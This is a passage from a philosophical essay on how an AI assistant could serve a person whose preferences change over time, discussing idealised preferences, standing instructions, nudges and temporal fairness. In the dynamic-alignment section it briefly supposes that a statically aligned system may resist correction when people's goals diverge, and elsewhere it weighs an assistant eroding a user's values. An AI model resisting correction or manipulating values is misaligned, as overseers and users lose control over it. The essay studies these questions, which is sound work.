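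| | Chance that soldiering is worth 9 | Utility of soldiering | Utility of civilian life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she admires it | 90% | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she disapproves | 10% | 1.8 | 5 |

The two later estimates of soldiering average 5, which is her present estimate. That estimate already reflects both possible selves, so she doesn't have to choose between them or weight them.

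Effie can't predict how her mind will change, but some people can predict how theirs will. If Fernando expects his values to shift for no good reason, he can ignore the later ones. Similarly, someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that they will soon be sure they are floating in outer space, but that gives them no reason to believe it now. Franklin is harder to advise. He would rather give a tenth of his pension to health charities than to educational ones, but he knows he will prefer education when he retires. He thinks both views are reasonable and expects no new evidence.

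On the objectivist's account, Franklin should treat his retired self like a colleague who has studied the same evidence and disagrees. How far he should move towards his retired self's view depends on how reliable he thinks each of them is. Pettigrew borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people in a room judge a series of claims. Each time, nine are right and one is wrong, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. If you judge a claim to be true, you should be 90% confident. If you then ask one of the others at random and they disagree, one of you must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so your confidence should fall to 50%. If they agree, you can be certain. Franklin should adjust his estimates similarly and then act on the result. His retired self couldn't call this unfair, because both selves were trying to get the same fact right.

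Pettigrew rejects the theory because it requires too many facts about what is objectively better. He accepts that there are some such facts, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the theory also requires facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, a life among books better than one spent in nature, and particle physics better than playing in a band. It also requires facts about how much better, because the formula averages amounts.

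An objectivist could reply that the objective facts take people's tastes into account. Perhaps work has value when it suits the person doing it, and the work that suits Blandine changed when she moved from music to physics. Her earlier and later selves would then be no more in conflict than those of someone who wants lunch at noon but not at two. But this reply has worrying implications for people who can choose their future tastes. It implies that Aneri should join the police if she will end up more satisfied there, whatever she values now, and that the activist should learn to like oppression. Pettigrew makes much the same objection to theories that give a person a single, unchanging utility function.

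Pettigrew notes that objectivists could also hold a more liberal view, which doesn't require a single utility function. The facts about value might settle some comparisons and leave others open, so that physics and music are both worthy and neither is better. This view is easier to believe, but it also means that neither of Blandine's selves has made a mistake, and that no evidence could make them agree. An objectivist who wants to resolve every conflict between selves has to defend the stricter view that a single utility function is correct.

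### Can one informed judge compare every life?

Many philosophers who doubt that there is one true utility function still think that what is good for a person is whatever that person would want with full information. This view requires a single informed standpoint from which the person can compare the lives open to them. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is "unworkable". In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of choices about how the informed self could learn what each life is like.

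Suppose an informed version of the woman of twenty must compare reporting from wars with living in the small town. If she has lived neither life, she may lack knowledge that only experience gives, as L. A. Paul says of people who have never had children. She could live one life and then the other. But a quiet town is a different experience for someone who remembers ten years of war than for someone who never left, so her second life wouldn't be the one she was meant to judge. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But her judgments from different lives may then conflict, and she would need a further reason to trust one over another.

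In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati argued that how someone experiences a life depends partly on their temperament and interests, and that no single personality could have all the traits needed to appreciate every life from the inside.

*Against utilitarianism* also lists several replies. One is that an informed self with enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life accurately without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Stephen Campbell argues that the ranking only has to be roughly accurate, as when people compare flavours of ice cream. Gwern adds that Sobel seems to demand a judge who never errs, and that no moral theory could meet this demand.

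These replies refute the claim that lives can't be compared at all. As one reader of Gwern's essay points out, anyone can see that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. The replies are less useful in close cases, where two equally informed versions of the same person might give different answers and an approximate judge helps least.

A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes that the informed self should judge possible lives by the person's current values, without having to adopt the desires that each life would produce. A person addicted to heroin may think heroin is a wonderful idea, but the commenter doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to supply it. The proposal works for heroin, but the war reporter's current values at twenty differ from those at forty-five, so it produces two well-informed judges who may disagree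 as much as before.

### Where reflection leads

Even a single person's reflection might lead to several different sets of values. Carlsmith points out that the order in which someone reads books, meets people and has experiences can affect what they end up valuing. This often happens in ordinary life, as when someone falls in love with an admirer of the Stoics, reads Seneca, makes new friends and comes to care about different things. Full information might not cancel out these effects, because a person who knows all the facts still has to decide what to do about conflicts between their values.

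It can also be unclear whether a change in preferences is an insight or damage. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too would call it brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. The altruist's idealised preferences therefore depend on whether the ideal process of reflection includes reading the novel.

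If there were an objective truth about value, one could at least say that the better process is the one more likely to find it. *Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch on this point. People check the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if a person's reactions determine what is valuable for them, it is unclear why their reactions under ideal conditions should count for more than their actual ones.

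Somebody therefore has to choose the process, and Carlsmith considers three ways to choose it. The first is to find a process that is best whatever the person's attitudes, but beyond full information he sees no neutral reason to prefer, say, vivid imagination or a calm mood. The second is to use the process the person favours now, but people may be mistaken about how to reflect, or torn about it, just as they may be torn about what to want. The third is to use the process they would favour after idealisation, which is circular, since even a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

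The second way has a further difficulty when a person's values change. At twenty the woman might trust travel and argument, and at forty-five she might trust long talks with people who know her well. Each process could favour the preferences she held when she chose it. Choosing between the processes would then raise the original question of which self's preferences count.

Carlsmith allows that many different processes of reflection might lead to roughly the same values, in which case these worries would matter little, but he doesn't think people should rely on this. He thinks a person can choose to give their imagined wiser selves some authority, but must still decide partly for themselves who to become. On that view, a developer who builds one process of reflection into an AI system takes part of the decision away from the user.

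### Smaller steps

Stuart Armstrong's proposal involves much less idealisation. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he starts from the fact that people have few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A friend's question or a news item can bring out others. An AI system would estimate how a person would judge various situations if briefly prompted to think about each one, within a period of perhaps a week. It wouldn't estimate what they would think if they were cleverer.

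Some of the prompts would be new to the person, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe. Armstrong calls this the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition. Each prompt has to be short and the first in its period, so that the AI reports the person's values and has little chance to change them. Most of the predictions are about questions that nobody will ask the person.

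Armstrong's method avoids the egoist novel, which takes too long to count as a brief prompt. But he expects the answers to contradict one another sometimes, depending on how and when the questions are asked, and more often when the questions are unfamiliar. The method collects the conflicts between a person's preferences and leaves them for a later stage.

For that stage, Armstrong turns to people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone's favourite film may change with their mood. That needs no correction if they are happy for it to change, but if they would like to be rid of their worst moods, the choices they make in those moods should count for less. The runner may wish, on both Sunday and Monday, that she cared less about a warm bed at seven in the morning. If so, her selves agree about which preference to trust, and a helper has a good reason to side with the plan without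 favouring the earlier self.

It is less clear that such wishes should always take priority. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Giang could remove the tension by coming to value frivolity more or by giving up the wish to. He compares this to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C and also that it isn't below 30°C. They have to give up one of the beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. Pettigrew sees no principled reason to give priority to preferences about preferences. These can also change over the years, so a person's earlier and later selves may disagree about them too.

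### What reflection can settle, and what would show it

Information is most likely to help when a self is wrong about the facts. It would reconcile Alfred's two selves, and it should help people who reverse their plans because they expected to have more free time than they did. It wouldn't help the runner, who knew on Sunday how the bed would feel. Reflection might help her, if she takes back her choice when somebody reminds her of the plan. If she defends the choice, her selves differ about how much present comfort matters, which is close to a difference in basic values. The war reporter, Blandine and Franklin may all differ from their later selves in this way. Reflection could even create conflict, since two selves who agree only because of a shared mistake may disagree once they correct it.

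How much conflict would remain is partly an empirical question. The kidney experiments are relevant, but they tested whether people repeat their judgments, not what people would judge after careful reflection.

In a better test, people would rank the same dated options at two times some years apart. At each time, they would rank the options once before and once after studying the same facts and the strongest arguments on every side. If reflection removes the conflict, the two considered rankings should be closer than the two initial ones. Researchers would have to collect the earlier considered ranking at the time, because they could not recover it years later. They would also need a comparison group who answered twice without the arguments, since people may become more consistent by answering more carefully the second time.

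To test Carlsmith's worry, researchers should randomize the order of the arguments. Suppose 100 people read the case for adventure first and another 100 read the case for a quiet life first. If the average ranking differs between the groups, the path of reflection affects what people conclude. If the averages match, the order may still matter, because it could push some people one way and others the opposite way. Researchers could look for this by giving each person several similar choices with the arguments in different orders.

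Agreement after reflection would be strong evidence of what a person's selves have in common only if the process couldn't have produced agreement on almost anything. A persuasive AI tutor could bring all of them to the same view by being equally persuasive each time. To test for this, researchers could give some participants a tutor that argues for the opposite conclusion. If those participants come to agree with their tutor just as reliably, the agreement reflects the tutor's skill more than anything the selves share.

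## Can an AI serve a changing person without combining the preferences?

An AI system can serve a changing person without combining their preferences into one objective, but it still has to choose which preference to follow each time two of them conflict. Suppose that on Monday Alice told her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and on Friday evening she asks for a burger. An assistant that maximises a weighted average of her utilities needs the weights and a common scale before it can respond. Several proposals would let an assistant respond without either.

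### Acting as a good assistant would

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that nobody knows how to weight a person's past, present and future selves, and that aggregating them leaves out the "practical unity" that makes someone a person and not just a collection of conscious moments. Someone who raises a child or trains for a marathon has to act as one agent for years. A defender of aggregation could reply that this unity doesn't determine what Alice should eat, since she is the same person on both days and wants different things.

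Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with the norms of its role. They note that developers already do this to some extent. People who compare chatbot responses for training usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would enjoy more as users. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision without trying to optimise the person's life. They understand that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating or restricting them. The system would still learn what each user prefers, but separately from learning how to help.

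On Friday, such an assistant would probably remind Alice of her rule, ask whether anything has changed and accept her answer. But the ideal can also support refusing her the burger if she still values her health above all. If her values have changed, refusing would restrict that change. The role doesn't specify how sure the assistant must be before it treats a request as a lapse. Human roles differ on this, since a waiter would bring the burger and a dietitian might argue with her first.

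This proposal also raises the question of who defines the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively. Meanwhile, developers write their own rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company's published rules for its models' behaviour have changed substantially since the first version in 2024. Alice could therefore give the same instruction and make the same request in different years and get different treatment, even if her preferences had stayed the same.

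### Doing what the person wants now

A statically aligned AI system keeps pursuing what people wanted when its developers trained it, while a dynamically aligned one pursues what they want now. Suppose a woman asks a gardener to plant her favourite flower, the rose. If she later prefers tulips, a static gardener keeps planting roses and a dynamic one switches to tulips.

An assistant that had permanently adopted Alice's Monday preferences would refuse to order the burger this Friday and every Friday after, while a dynamic assistant would order it. An advantage of dynamic alignment is that the system accepts correction, because its only aim is what people want now. A static system may resist correction once people's goals differ from its own. However, static alignment is probably easier to produce, because its target doesn't move. Tests of behaviour can't distinguish the two kinds of system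 until people's wishes change.

What Alice wants now is also ambiguous. On Friday she wants a burger, but she may still want an assistant that refuses to order her one. Her Monday rule is a standing instruction, meant to govern later requests, and it would be useless if the assistant always obeyed her latest message. A developer could make such a rule work in at least three ways:

- **A reminder.** The assistant mentions the rule and then orders the burger.
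- **A delay.** It orders the burger only if Alice still wants it in an hour.
- **A lock.** It refuses until the rule expires at the end of the month.

The reminder leaves the final decision to Alice's Friday self, the lock leaves it to her Monday self, and the delay leaves it to whatever self she is an hour later. The rule "do what she wants now" doesn't determine which of these to build, so a developer who adopts dynamic alignment must still decide when an old instruction stops counting as a current wish.

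### Limiting how a person may change

*Constructive Alignment* lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits, including the influence budget and the ban on increasing factual errors. Another limit concerns coherence. The paper divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. It adds up the disagreement between these layers over time:

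$$J_{\text{coh}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} D_t$$

Here D_t is the disagreement at time t, and γ, which is at most 1, can make later disagreement count for less. The total must stay within a tolerance that somebody sets.

If each layer is a ranking, we can measure the disagreement between two layers by counting the pairs of options they rank in opposite orders. Suppose Alice is choosing among salad, pasta and a burger, and we compare only her wants and her values.

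| | Her wants, best first | Her values, best first | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Salad, pasta, burger | Salad, pasta, burger | 0 |
| Friday, if she is tempted | Burger, pasta, salad | Salad, pasta, burger | 3 |
| Friday, if her values have changed | Burger, pasta, salad | Burger, pasta, salad | 0 |

The measure detects temptation by comparing a person's wants with their values at a single time, so it gives a score of zero to a woman who has reversed every preference since Monday. An assistant could also improve the score by wearing down her values until they matched her wants, though the influence budget would restrict this.

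Conflict over time falls under a different limit, which requires that the person broadly endorse the outcome at the end of the period. Whether Alice gets the burger can therefore depend on when the period ends. On Friday night she has just enjoyed her dinner, but by Sunday she may wish the assistant had refused. The paper acknowledges that endorsement depends on when the system checks, and suggests that a version covering a longer period is possible.

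When the system is unsure what someone wants, or finds that their preferences conflict, it should favour keeping their options open. Ordering one burger closes off few options, so the assistant could order it and leave the rule in place for next week. It should be slower to cancel Alice's place in a treatment programme.

*Constructive Alignment* doesn't fully give up a combined objective, however. The system estimates a person's well-being over the whole period, which includes the satisfaction of their preferences. Unless the limits leave only one policy, the system still needs a way to weigh satisfaction on Monday against satisfaction on Friday.

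### Learning the reasons behind a preference

A preference for a burger over a salad looks the same whether it comes from a craving, pressure from friends or a considered view about how to live. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems need "thick models of value", which record why people want things and distinguish lasting values from passing wants. They don't think written principles are enough. For example, a system told to be helpful still has to work out whether giving a student the answers to a take-home exam would help.

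One version represents a value as what someone pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. When Alice says she wants to eat healthily, the assistant would ask what she means. If she cares about having energy and enjoying exercise, and not about her blood test results, a burger after a long walk might fit Monday's instruction, and the conflict would have come from how she worded it.

Thick models are also meant to distinguish improvements in a person's values from drift. On one account, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or an omission. Alice might realise that her strict diet left no room for eating with friends, which would be a reason to revise it. On another account, two conflicting values can both belong to a more comprehensive one. Someone torn between honesty and tact may find that they value both as ways of respecting the other person, which explains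 when each should come first.

Edelman and colleagues describe an early trial by Oliver Klingefjord and others, in which people considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A language model interviewed the participants, and some began by saying bluntly that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one. On reflection, they said they would pay attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

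That trial settled differences between people. An assistant could ask Alice the same question about her own values, but she would have to answer as one of her selves. On Monday she may think it wiser to put health first, and by Friday to enjoy her life. If neither view corrects a mistake in the other, thick models explain the disagreement without resolving it. That leaves the question of who may judge whether a change is an improvement. Edelman and colleagues say that the approach is mostly theoretical so far, and that telling real help with moral questions from subtle manipulation is still an open problem.

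### Giving each self a turn

An assistant that can't satisfy two selves at once might satisfy them at different times. Klassen and colleagues call this "temporal pluralism". They propose it for groups, such as friends who share a restaurant-booking assistant, but it could also work for one person whose wishes alternate. Alice's assistant could enforce her rule from Monday to Thursday and suspend it on Fridays. She would then get her burger, unless she had already used that week's exception.

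How often the system checks for fairness determines how long one of a person's selves can be kept waiting. In the restaurant example, the system multiplies together how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, which favours an even split, but it does so only after every ten restaurants. Suppose Alice has a self that wants salad and a self that wants burgers. If the system checked after every dinner, one self would have a count of 1 after the first dinner and the other would have 0. The product would be zero whichever food she ate, so every possible schedule would get the same score. Checking after ten dinners avoids this, but five salads followed by five burgers then scores as well as alternating between them.

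Turn-taking suits selves that come back, like the runner's evening and morning selves. A friend who misses out this week can choose next week, but the woman's twenty-year-old self, who wanted to be a war reporter, won't be there to take a turn when she is forty-five. Some choices, such as whether to have a child, can't be divided into turns. Even where turns are possible, somebody has to decide how many each self gets. Klassen and colleagues note that an equal share of the time may not be fair if some periods matter more than others. The schedule also works only if the assistant may refuse Alice when she asks for a second burger on Saturday.

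### When may an earlier self bind a later one?

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers a smaller temptation. At one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that by 1:31 he will wish he had stopped after five. He would rather not log on at all than lose half an hour, so without help the sensible choice is to stay off. An app that logs him out after five minutes gets him what he wants.

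The app takes away an option he would have chosen at 1:05. Many philosophers think removing such options makes people less autonomous. Whether the app does so depends on whose autonomy matters. It reduces the autonomy of the self at 1:05, but the whole person may count as autonomous, because he has directed his life in a way he largely endorses. Pettigrew presents this as an unsolved problem.

He does question the rule that people must always stick to the plan that once seemed best. Under that rule, someone who made a plan for their whole life could never change it, and he sees no clear reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. He also observes that people side with the earlier self more readily when a change is temporary than when it is lasting, as with becoming a parent. By that standard, a lock on Friday's burger is easier to defend if Alice is likely to be grateful on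 Saturday than if she has spent months coming to care more about enjoyable meals. The assistant may be unable to tell these cases apart on Friday evening, which is a reason to prefer a delay to a lock.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) offers a more definite test, though he wrote it for governments. A nudge steers people's choices without removing any option, for example by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and clear thinking. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later found a flaw in this proposal. A government might nudge someone who prefers to stay childless into adopting. The new parent would come to love the child and be glad of the nudge, but only because the nudge had changed what they value.

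Pettigrew uses the second case in the table below to show that asking people both before and after can also fail.

| Utility of each life | Before: childless | Before: parent | After adopting: childless | After adopting: parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so the nudge passes. But a childless life would be worth 120 to the person living it, and a life as a parent would be worth 12. Pettigrew therefore asks whether the person's weighted average over their selves favours the nudge at both times. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 before the choice. Staying childless scores 120, because the person's values would not change, so the nudge fails.

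For the happy parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38 and staying childless scores 12. The nudge now passes, although this is the kind of case that made the original test look wrong. The result depends on how much the new parent values parenthood. If that value were 20 instead of 128, adopting would score only 11 and the nudge would fail. A large enough change of heart can therefore still justify pushing people into something they don't now want.

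Refusing Alice's order restricts her more than a nudge would, so a lock should at least have to pass this test. Suppose that on Monday she gives Friday's salad a value of 8 and a burger 4, and that on Friday she gives the salad 6 and the burger 9. If she always gives her present self three quarters of the weight, the salad wins on Monday by 7.5 to 5.25, but the burger wins on Friday by 7.75 to 6.5, so the lock fails. If she weights both selves equally, the salad wins on both days by 7 to 6.5, and the lock passes. If she has returned to Monday's values by Saturday, the lock would pass that day with either set of weights. To apply the test, the assistant would need to know her weights and which day counts as "after".

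Pettigrew accepts that such weights are hard to discover and that many people have never settled on any. In that case, he would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it at both times, because he thinks it is an abuse of power for a government to shape people's goals, even if they come to endorse them. He suggests the same may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. An assistant that handled someone's meals, money and messages might have that much power. If the nudger and the person being nudged disagree about what is rational, such as how far to discount one's retirement, he would nearly always defer to the person being nudged.

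### Are the weights still there?

A critic could say that these proposals still use weights implicitly. Monday's Alice prefers the salad by 4 units and Friday's prefers the burger by 3, so ordering the burger maximises a weighted average only if Friday's self gets more than 4/7 of the weight. An assistant that always obeys the latest request acts as if Friday's self had all the weight, and one that enforces the lock acts as if she had none. The good assistant, who asks a question and then accepts the answer, also sides with Friday's self. Developers who decline to choose weights may therefore be choosing them without noticing.

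This is right about which self gets her way, but it goes too far in claiming that every decision must have weights behind it. The figure of 4/7 assumes that her two selves share a scale. If they don't, the assistant has still favoured one self, but there is no fact about how much weight it gave that self.

An assistant's decisions also needn't fit any fixed set of weights. Suppose that on Friday night Alice asks the assistant to order a burger and send a resignation letter, and that her two selves disagree equally strongly about both. The assistant might order the burger at once but hold the letter until morning, because she can eat differently tomorrow but can't unsend the letter. A critic could find weights that match these decisions by counting lost options as part of the outcomes, but those weights would only summarise decisions the assistant made on other grounds.

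The main reply to the critic is that acceptable help doesn't require an optimum. As Carroll and colleagues noted, people already help changing friends and relatives without a general theory. The people they help can judge them by whether they listened, told the truth and allowed a change of mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue, in discussing groups, that the preferences people state are information about what matters, not what ultimately matters. If the same holds for one person, the assistant can treat Monday's instruction as evidence about what Alice cares about, rather than as a vote, and ask how good that evidence still is on Friday.

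The reply rebuts the claim that an assistant must first find the correct weights, but it is less convincing as a defence of whatever an assistant happens to do. A friend who always gives in to Alice affects only her, and she has other friends, whereas a developer's default settles the same conflict in the same way for millions of people. Even a slight bias towards the latest request could therefore undo many plans. This bias can be measured without a scale of utility, by counting how often a new request overrides a standing instruction. If that happened in 990 of 1,000 conflicts, including those where users had asked the assistant to hold firm, standing instructions would do little more than remind users of what they had planned.
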